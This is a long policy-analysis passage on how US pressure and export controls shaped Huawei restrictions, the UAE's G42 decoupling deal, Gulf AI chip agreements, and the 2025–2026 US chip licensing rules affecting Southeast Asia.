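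*Technology War Frontier* (Li 2024), a master's thesis covering 185 countries, counts a country as restrictive if it banned Huawei or joined the Clean Network. About a fifth of them did. Countries that received more American arms were more likely to be restrictive, and countries that received more Chinese arms were less likely to be. Other things being equal, a country at the 75th percentile of American arms transfers was about 19 percentage points more likely to be restrictive than one that received none. These estimates come from a linear regression, which is easy to interpret but can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

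Li also found that countries trading more with China were more likely to restrict Huawei, the opposite of what economic dependence would predict, and interprets this as protectionism. But Li used trade figures predicted from the size of two economies and the distance between them, not actual trade, so the result may mean only that large economies restrict Huawei more. That would agree with Christie and colleagues. Both studies also link American arms to restrictions on Huawei, though neither can tell whether countries were following the United States or shared its concerns.

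Neither study measured American pressure directly or included the price of equipment, which Vietnamese officials gave as a reason for buying from Chinese suppliers. The independent effect of pressure therefore remains unknown. Comparing countries that Washington pressed with those it did not would probably understate the effect, since Washington had most reason to press governments already leaning towards Huawei. Britain's reversal is better evidence that pressure can work, but there it worked through sanctions on Huawei. The UAE, by contrast, resisted pressure with a $23 billion arms deal at stake.

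Countries' positions have also changed since 2021. Canada, a NATO member, moved to a full ban in May 2022. Christie and colleagues had put Singapore, Vietnam and Malaysia in their second-strictest category, but operators in two of the three have since signed with Chinese suppliers. Allies seem to have tightened their restrictions while hedging states loosened theirs, though these cases are too few to establish a rule.

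### Security rules with and without exclusion

Removing a supplier does not make a network secure, as the R Street Institute (2020), an American think tank, argued in a comparison of American, British and German policy. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of the largest American telecoms companies, whose main networks did not depend on Huawei. The hackers exploited weaknesses in other companies' equipment and reached systems used for lawful wiretaps.

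Britain had the most thorough inspection regime for Huawei. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where staff with British security clearance examined its products, and an oversight board that included British intelligence officials reported on the results. In 2019 the board found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. The centre was a demanding safeguard because outsiders did the checking and published unflattering findings. However, inspectors could find careless code but could not show that a later update would be harmless or that Huawei would refuse an order from Beijing.

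The mobile industry also has a supplier-neutral scheme, NESAS, under which auditors review how a company develops its equipment and laboratories test the products against common standards. Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia have all taken part. A hedging state can require these tests without offending anyone. India went further by creating a list of approved "trusted sources" without naming China in the rule. NESAS does not address a home government's legal power over a supplier, which is the risk that worried the US government most.

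Among the Southeast Asian cases, Singapore linked its supplier choice most closely to security rules. Its regulator judged bids for the national licences partly on network design and resilience, and the rules applied whichever company an operator chose. Vietnam's Clean Network pledge, by contrast, concerned who supplied the equipment, so it offered little guidance once Chinese companies returned. In November 2025, Western officials in Hanoi discussed whether operators could isolate the areas with Chinese equipment from the rest of the network. The telecoms lawyer Innocenzo Genna told Reuters that antenna suppliers could still gain access to network data.

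The United States offered most of these countries no fallback set of safeguards to adopt if they refused to exclude Huawei. In the Gulf, Washington could have proposed something like the South Korean arrangement around American bases, since the main military worry there was also about particular sites. It would have cost the UAE much less than replacing a national network, though it would not have settled the dispute over the Chinese port facility.

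On paper, Indonesia's trade agreement comes closer to a safeguard condition, because Article 5.2 sets a standard for suppliers instead of naming any. But it also requires Jakarta to consult Washington about suppliers that fail the standard, and Washington has already decided against Huawei and ZTE.

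## Gulf data centres: American chips in return for cutting Chinese ties

The UAE would not take Huawei out of its national phone network to get the F-35, but it gave up much more in AI, mainly through one company, G42. Founded in 2018, G42 is an Abu Dhabi holding company with businesses in data centres, cloud services, health care and AI models. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. Washington could therefore press the Emirati leadership through G42, without asking the whole country to change suppliers.

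### American pressure on G42

As G42 grew, it used computing infrastructure from Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, raised G42's Chinese ties with Sheikh Tahnoun, according to The Decoder, which cites a New York Times investigation. American officials feared that G42 would pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the government in Beijing. They pushed it to break with Huawei and others, according to Fortune (2023).

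Some American officials may have believed that G42 technology had already reached China. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Middle East Eye, that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had gone to Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. If its report is accurate, the transfer came before G42 had promised Washington anything, so it explains why officials were worried but is little evidence of whether G42 keeps its promises.

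G42 negotiated with BIS during 2023. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. Listing would have ended G42's access to Nvidia chips, while compliance meant it could expect assured access to them.

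In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. The next month Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, still asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, joined the G42 board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, no government is a party to it, though Microsoft says the companies drew it up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

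Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

The companies have described the assurance agreement but not published it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists its subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) says that G42 and its affiliates do no business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted foreign parties. It also says that a compliance committee from the two companies meets every quarter and that their staff review progress every week.

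G42 also adopted Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, which govern how it designs and uses AI applications. The policies require safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The package therefore included safety conditions as well as security ones, which is unusual in the chip deals. Microsoft had a strong interest in all these conditions because the models run on its cloud under its name.

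CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by American researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024, gives more of the deal's terms. Citing the news site Semafor, it reports that the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and from sharing the technology with other governments or militaries without Microsoft's permission. Contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit.

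The surveillance ban matters because G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that took part in hacking journalists and human rights activists. The ban limits what the UAE's rulers can do at home, and the research on World Bank loans suggests that governments resist such rules most. The UAE accepted the ban, at least on paper, but an auditor looking for Chinese hackers would not necessarily notice if an Emirati agency broke it.

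### What G42 gave up and what remained

G42 told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 it had sold its shares in ByteDance and in two former parts of Huawei, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. Its $10 billion investment fund later said it had sold everything it held in China. G42 also said it was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei equipment. That is more than Microsoft invested, though a G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei machines.

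The hardware claim therefore has outside support, though from an investor that put $1.5 billion into G42. The share sales are more doubtful. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. If so, G42 complied, but its chairman still oversees the assets. The bargaining model predicts this kind of evasion when an exclusive deal requires a state to give up something it can quietly recover.

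Other Emirati companies did not cut their Chinese ties. The state telecom operator e& signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on making its networks and data centres more energy-efficient. It also owned 40 percent of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's AI data centres, and G42 held the rest. The CSIS researchers could not tell whether Huawei's work for e& would touch any site that an American company runs.

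G42 also used Chinese software. In September 2025, it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on Alibaba's open model Qwen. Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai the following month. The UAE's non-oil trade with China reached $82 billion in 2023, up 34 percent in two years.

Emirati officials were fairly frank about these limits. One told the researchers that decoupling had to happen "in that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology shared with the United States. Another called complete decoupling from China "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. The UAE accepted an exclusion demand for one company in one layer and kept hedging almost everywhere else.

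China did not publicly retaliate against the UAE for giving up Huawei servers, although it has punished other countries for less. The CSIS researchers think this silence might reflect a quiet understanding between Beijing and Abu Dhabi. By contrast, Ericsson seems to have lost a large part of its Chinese business because Sweden openly banned Huawei.

### What the safeguards cost

G42 showed visiting CSIS researchers documents listing its security controls, including the terms of American export licences, such as inspections, record-keeping and a duty to tell BIS about any breach. G42 had also adopted more than 100 controls from an American government standard for information systems, and it checked new customers closely, especially those who wanted to train advanced models. The researchers found nothing to contradict G42's statement that its data centre matched normal American commercial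 practice, but they doubted that this would be enough against a determined state.

The researchers had arranged their meetings partly through the UAE's embassy, and a tour is no substitute for an inspection. Their hosts' complaints are still informative. Nobody is reported to have complained about losing Huawei's hardware, but a G42 executive said that compliance had made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to rivals with looser rules. The executive wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere.

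Emirati officials complained mainly that the Americans kept changing the terms. One said that the government was reluctant to cut more ties with China until Washington gave it a clear road map to a better export classification. Officials also resented being put in the same restrictive category as Yemen and Pakistan. A senior Microsoft representative said that the Chinese company Huawei was using the slow American approvals "to the extreme" to win Emirati officials back.

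The UAE had some reason for impatience. G42 broke with Huawei in late 2023, but the US approved Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-run site only about a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then put the UAE in a middle tier with a cap on chips, despite G42's break with Huawei.

### The agreements of 2025

In May 2025, President Trump toured the Gulf, having just abandoned that rule. The United States and the UAE agreed on a technology cooperation framework, extending to the whole country a bargain that had covered one company. G42 announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

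Saudi Arabia also made agreements during the same tour. Its sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company meant to be roughly the Saudi equivalent of the UAE's G42. Amazon's cloud business and Humain announced a joint investment of $5 billion.

Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licences for Microsoft to ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE, under safeguards that Microsoft called "stringent", according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Microsoft attributes its earlier licences, granted under the Biden administration, largely to its work on cybersecurity and national security requirements.

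G42 and Humain did not get permission to buy chips on their own account until 19 November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Commerce Department allowed each of them to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not specify, and the department said that BIS would monitor compliance continuously.

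According to Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 such chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7 percent of Stargate UAE. Earlier on the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Releasing chips in instalments gave Washington something to withhold if either company broke the rules. Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements, so that companies would know what to build and every trusted partner would face the same ones.

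Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the governments and companies from knowing whether G42 or Humain has met the conditions, or even whether both face the same ones. There is no public finding that either has diverted chips since the approvals, which is mildly reassuring, but a breach would probably stay confidential for some time.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took the country off two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the most favoured group for export licensing, which consists largely of NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only member of the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according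 to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

Even after the upgrade, companies in the UAE need a licence for advanced AI chips unless BIS has put them on a list. BIS uses the same list to determine who is eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that lets exporters ship many military and dual-use goods without applying each time if they meet conditions such as keeping records.

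| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications | No | None |
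| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | None |

Even listed buyers remain subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which requires a licence, whatever the destination, for certain uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, and certain users, such as companies on the Entity List. G42 still could not lawfully pass its chips to Huawei under the new rule.

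The unusual term is the deadline for G42 and Core42, which must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply again for approval. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. It could mean moving the headquarters, reincorporating in the United States or selling a majority to American owners. These would have very different effects, since G42 would be much the same company if it reincorporated in Delaware with Sheikh Tahnoun still in control.

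G42 seems to be looking for American shareholders. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling them some of its shares, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September G42 was in exploratory talks with investors to raise billions of dollars, Al Bayan reported, citing Bloomberg.

The ownership demand is not clearly an exclusion or a safeguard. G42 could meet it without the UAE dropping any Chinese supplier. But an American company would be subject to American law in everything it did, and it could not return to Huawei simply because Abu Dhabi had changed its mind. If G42 does become American, its break with China will be much more durable than a promise could make it. The demand is also new, and it came after G42 had already removed its Chinese hardware, which left the company with a weaker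 fallback than in 2023.

The rule also removes the usual place for safeguards, because BIS normally writes its conditions into a licence. The requirements of November 2025 presumably still apply to the chips approved then, but G42 can now import more chips without a licence, and the rule attaches no comparable security or reporting duties to those. The framework between the two governments may contain some. BIS also says it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there against smuggling. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for others in the region, and it expects Washington's requirements for those others to be shaped by the compliance systems that some Emirati companies built for earlier licences.

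### The reasons given, and the objections

BIS justified the upgrade by citing decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited the quality of Emirati export controls and the UAE's investments in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. None of its stated reasons concerned Huawei or China. G42's 2023 agreement may have been a precondition that officials saw no need to repeat, but the text reads as a reward for a wartime ally and large investor.

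Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also pointed to reports that sensitive technology had leaked to China. In Italy, Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics feared G42 would rent its computing power to Beijing. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that G42's licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and that the new rule left no room for such debates inside the administration.

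The last objection is the most relevant to safeguards. Under licensing, officials who distrusted G42 could delay a shipment or add a condition to it, but under the rule they have to catch a violation first. Warren's point about World Liberty raises a different problem. If private business helped to win the upgrade, other hedging states cannot tell from it what Washington will offer in return for dropping Chinese suppliers.

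### What the war did to Gulf data centres

Iran answered the American and Israeli strikes with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud customers across the region lost services. The attacks exposed a weakness in the plan to put a large share of the world's AI computing in the Gulf, because data centres are large and stationary, and Iran regards Amazon's as American targets.

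The war does not seem to have changed the timetable for the Abu Dhabi campus. Its backers said in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026, and the EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave the same date in late October 2026. (By Soliman's ratio, 200 megawatts would need about 100,000 chips, nearly three times what G42 could buy under its own approval of 2025, which gives some idea of what the July rule was worth to it.)

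Saudi plans face a shortage of money as much as any danger from Iran. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain was preparing to list its shares and raise billions from outside investors while the kingdom restrained its spending. Hancock also thought Humain might struggle to find customers.

The war made American ties more valuable to Gulf rulers, since the United States helped defend them against Iran's missiles and China offered nothing similar. It also let them ask for more and concede less, because Washington needed their bases, airspace and cooperation. The UAE's reward came four and a half months after the war began and was larger than anything Washington had offered in talks over Huawei.

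### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain gave up less than G42 to exclude Huawei. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in 2025 that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. Because Humain was new, it had no Huawei servers to scrap and no Chinese shareholdings to sell. It got the same quantity of chips as G42, on the same day and with the same public conditions. The difference between the two companies fits the pattern in nonproliferation sanctions, where Washington found it easier to prevent a programme than to end one.

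The promise covered only hardware. In September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic-language model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described the move as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

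DeepSeek's models run in data centres in Dammam that belong to Aramco Digital, an arm of the Saudi state oil company, according to Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* The article suggests that the arrangement might let a Chinese company use restricted chips by renting them, and that good Chinese models give Gulf governments leverage over American suppliers. Huawei has run a cloud centre in Riyadh since 2023, Alibaba offers cloud services through a Saudi joint venture, and China is the biggest buyer of Saudi oil.

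Washington did not punish Humain for the MiniMax model. In the same month, the administration cleared the F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of new computing capacity, 50 of which will serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). One company can apparently use both American chips and a Chinese model, and this breaks no security condition as long as MiniMax cannot use the chips. If MiniMax did its training for Humain on Humain's Nvidia machines, the deal would raise the remote-access problem directly, but no public information shows where the training took place.

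Saudi Arabia kept its options open and got less favourable terms for importing American chips than the UAE. It is not in Country Group A:5, and no list lets its companies import chips without a licence. The difference may reflect China policy, but it may equally reflect the UAE's part in the war, its diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020, which Saudi Arabia lacks, or the scale of its investments in the United States.

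Qatar is a clearer example of a Gulf monarchy getting the strongest American protection on offer without a technology bargain like the UAE's. It hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and in October 2025 Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched a national AI company, Qai, only in December 2025, and joined the Canadian investor Brookfield in a $20 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Qatar made no public break with Chinese suppliers on the scale of G42's, and it too is outside group A:5.

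The Gulf deals also depend on American politics. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that lawmakers renewed their push for several chip-control bills after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and would survive the change. Sam Winter-Levy, who argued against demanding full decoupling, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to pay more attention to checks on how customers use the chips.

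### Reward, threat or protection

The order of events suggests that G42 was responding mainly to the threat. It sold its Chinese shares and began moving its cloud to Azure in November 2023, five months before Microsoft's investment and about a year before the first licences for Nvidia's better chips. At that point it had only a warning of punishment and an expectation of access, both of which came from American control of the chips. Losing Nvidia would have nearly ruined a company that sells computing power.

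The reward probably explains why the UAE went on complying. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to decouple in AI mainly because of America's technological lead. This account should be discounted a little, because officials had reason to please American visitors and would not volunteer that their country had given in to a threat. But the 5G dispute supports it. In the bargaining model's terms, the UAE had a strong fallback in phone networks, where it refused to drop Huawei, but a weak one in chips, where it agreed to cut Chinese ties.

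American military protection does not explain that difference, because the UAE depended on it in both cases. It may partly explain the generous rule of July 2026, which came after the war and cited it, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar also needed protection and got no such rule.

Exclusivity worked in Abu Dhabi under fairly unusual conditions. The demand fell on one company whose chairman helped to run the state, the Chinese alternative was poor, and the reward was enormous. The demand was also narrow enough that most of the UAE's business with China could continue. It resembles the one case in which exclusion makes good sense in the model, where the rival's equipment sits in the same building as the chips. The history of the F-35 suggests that if Washington had insisted that e& remove Huawei from the phone network before any chips were shipped, it would have got neither the removal nor a chip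 deal.

It is harder to say that exclusivity strengthened the safeguards, because G42 accepted both together and their effects cannot be separated in the UAE case. Humain accepted security and reporting requirements with much less exclusivity, and its chips came no more slowly. After the break with Huawei in the UAE, Washington lifted the licences through which it had imposed its safeguards there. A government that treats alignment as proof of good faith may stop making the checks it would need if the alignment turned out to be partial.

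## Chip licensing for whole countries and Southeast Asia's response

Washington bargained directly with the UAE, but it has set the terms for most other hedging states through general rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. A narrower rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers four Southeast Asian countries, Brazil, and data centres anywhere that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Under both rules, a buyer's access to chips depends partly on its location, so a careful company can need a licence because of what its neighbours did.

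### Caps and trusted operators

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required exporters to seek a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025), but eased the requirement for favoured countries. The top tier was the United States and fewer than twenty partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists no Gulf, South Asian or Southeast Asian country among them. The bottom tier was China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in the middle tier. These included India, the Gulf monarchies and most of Southeast Asia.

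BIS measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of nearly 16,000. Imports by each middle-tier country were capped at 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027. That is roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and a government could double the cap by giving Washington assurances, mainly about export controls and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap.

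Data centre operators could exceed the country cap by becoming verified end users. A company based in the middle tier could apply for national status, which allowed it to install up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's ordinary allowance. In return, it had to meet a demanding American government standard for computer security, guard its sites, vet its staff and report on its chips. Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal status, which covered their sites around the world, but they had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

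The rule also restricted exports of weights for the most advanced closed models, those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Without this control, a buyer who could not get the chips might get the finished model instead. Developers could still publish the weights of open models.

No government had to drop Chinese suppliers to receive its quota, and an operator could get more chips by guarding them better, so the rule came closer than the G42 deal to offering chips in exchange for safeguards alone. The caps were harder to defend as a safeguard, because chips sent to a well-guarded data centre in Singapore would count against the country's allowance as much as chips sent to a poorly guarded one, unless the operator had verified status.

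Most countries would not have reached their caps soon. India's publicly funded pool of computing power, for example, was to have about 19,000 chips. But the middle-tier label poorly suited governments that saw themselves as American partners, such as the UAE's. Microsoft, which planned data centres in many of these countries, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push the countries towards Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American allies.

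BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The verified-operator route was therefore never tested, so it is unknown how many Gulf or Southeast Asian companies would have accepted American inspection in exchange for a larger chip allowance.

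### The rule of November 2026

For the next eighteen months Washington had no general replacement, and Chinese companies could still legally use American chips abroad by renting access to them. Exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, which BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). But BIS had stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

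In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a data centre in Jakarta. INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, was to use the chips without bringing them into China.

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the site will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 760 H100s, at nearly 16,000 TPP each, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips. About four of Nvidia's large server racks hold that many Blackwell chips.

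This is a low limit for training models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same processing power as the H100, and the limit is little more than a third of that. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would come to seven or eight times the limit.

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites that share work and data as one system. Read literally, the rule doesn't count unlinked sites together. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, though training one large model that way would be awkward.

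The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for social media users. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the biggest Chinese users of computing power in Southeast Asia, can therefore keep using American chips there for their main businesses. But the same chips can also train language models, so someone has to check how the companies are using them.

A data centre that was supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days to get a licence to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". Gayed puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. If those assertions stand, operators who relied on BIS's old position could face legal trouble.

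The rule's other main provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher risk of diversion. Exporters do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided that they report the shipments. Monthly reports began on 1 December, according to Gayed. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower export status and the blacklisting of companies involved.

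| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging states it singled out | Almost all, in the middle tier | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Limit on chips per country | About 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with assurances | None |
| Rule on renting to Chinese companies | Part of the conditions for some licence exceptions | Licence above about 760 H100s |
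| Easier access for | Operators that met security requirements | Companies with American headquarters |
| Closed model weights | Licence for the most advanced | No control |

India was in the middle tier in 2025, but it is on neither the new list of five countries that need licences nor the older lists. Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need licences under the older lists.

Under the 2025 rule, a Malaysian company could have earned better access to chips by guarding them well. Under the new rule, good security would presumably help it get a licence, but it would need an American parent to get the exemption. Washington has made a similar demand of G42. A government that hedges to stay independent may find foreign ownership harder to accept than an audit.

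The affected governments had no formal chance to comment in advance because BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" one, which let it skip the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

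The timing also suggests that events in the United States mattered as much as what Southeast Asian governments had done. BIS released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. American investigators suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.

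### The first weeks

The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters account of that report, adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the halt also applied to American buyers, it went further than the rule requires. Because mistakes can bring heavy penalties, Nvidia would have good reason to stop all shipments until its lawyers had read the rule.

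Investors in Malaysia reacted before the rule took effect. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor, fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Much of it depends on borrowing, and a hall built for Nvidia servers earns little until they arrive, so even a short halt can make a loan harder to repay. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Reuters he was unsure how the rules would affect individual firms' financing. A one-day fall in share prices is weak evidence of lasting harm, and no wave of cancelled projects had been reported by early December.

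### Malaysia

The Malaysian government has had to decide several times how far to go with Huawei and with Washington. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls. Six days later, a Malaysian deputy communications minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 servers with those chips by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation. The trade ministry then said the project belonged to a private company, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

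The withdrawal looks like a concession to Washington, although there is no public record of an American request. Malaysia gave up little, because the project was small compared with the Nvidia data centres in the southern state of Johor. The government also made no permanent commitment to avoid Huawei's chips.

Malaysia went further on diversion. In March 2025 its then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked it to track every shipment of Nvidia chips. On 4 July Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and have to give 30 days' notice. The timing suggests that Malaysia acted to forestall the restrictions, and if so, it gained about sixteen months without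 them.

The permit rule applies to chips that leave Malaysia but not to remote access, which was already a known route. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal had described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained AI models there on about 300 rented servers, so they did not need to smuggle chips. At eight chips to a server, they used around 2,400 chips.

In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that fixed the American tariff on most of its goods at 19 percent. Malaysia agreed to align with unilateral American export controls and to keep its companies from supplying the goods those controls restricted. Taken literally, this would bind Malaysia to rules that Washington had not yet written. The next month, China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials that it had serious concerns about the agreement. Beijing had been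 silent when G42 gave up Huawei. That decision cost one Chinese company some business but did not commit the UAE to anything in future disputes.

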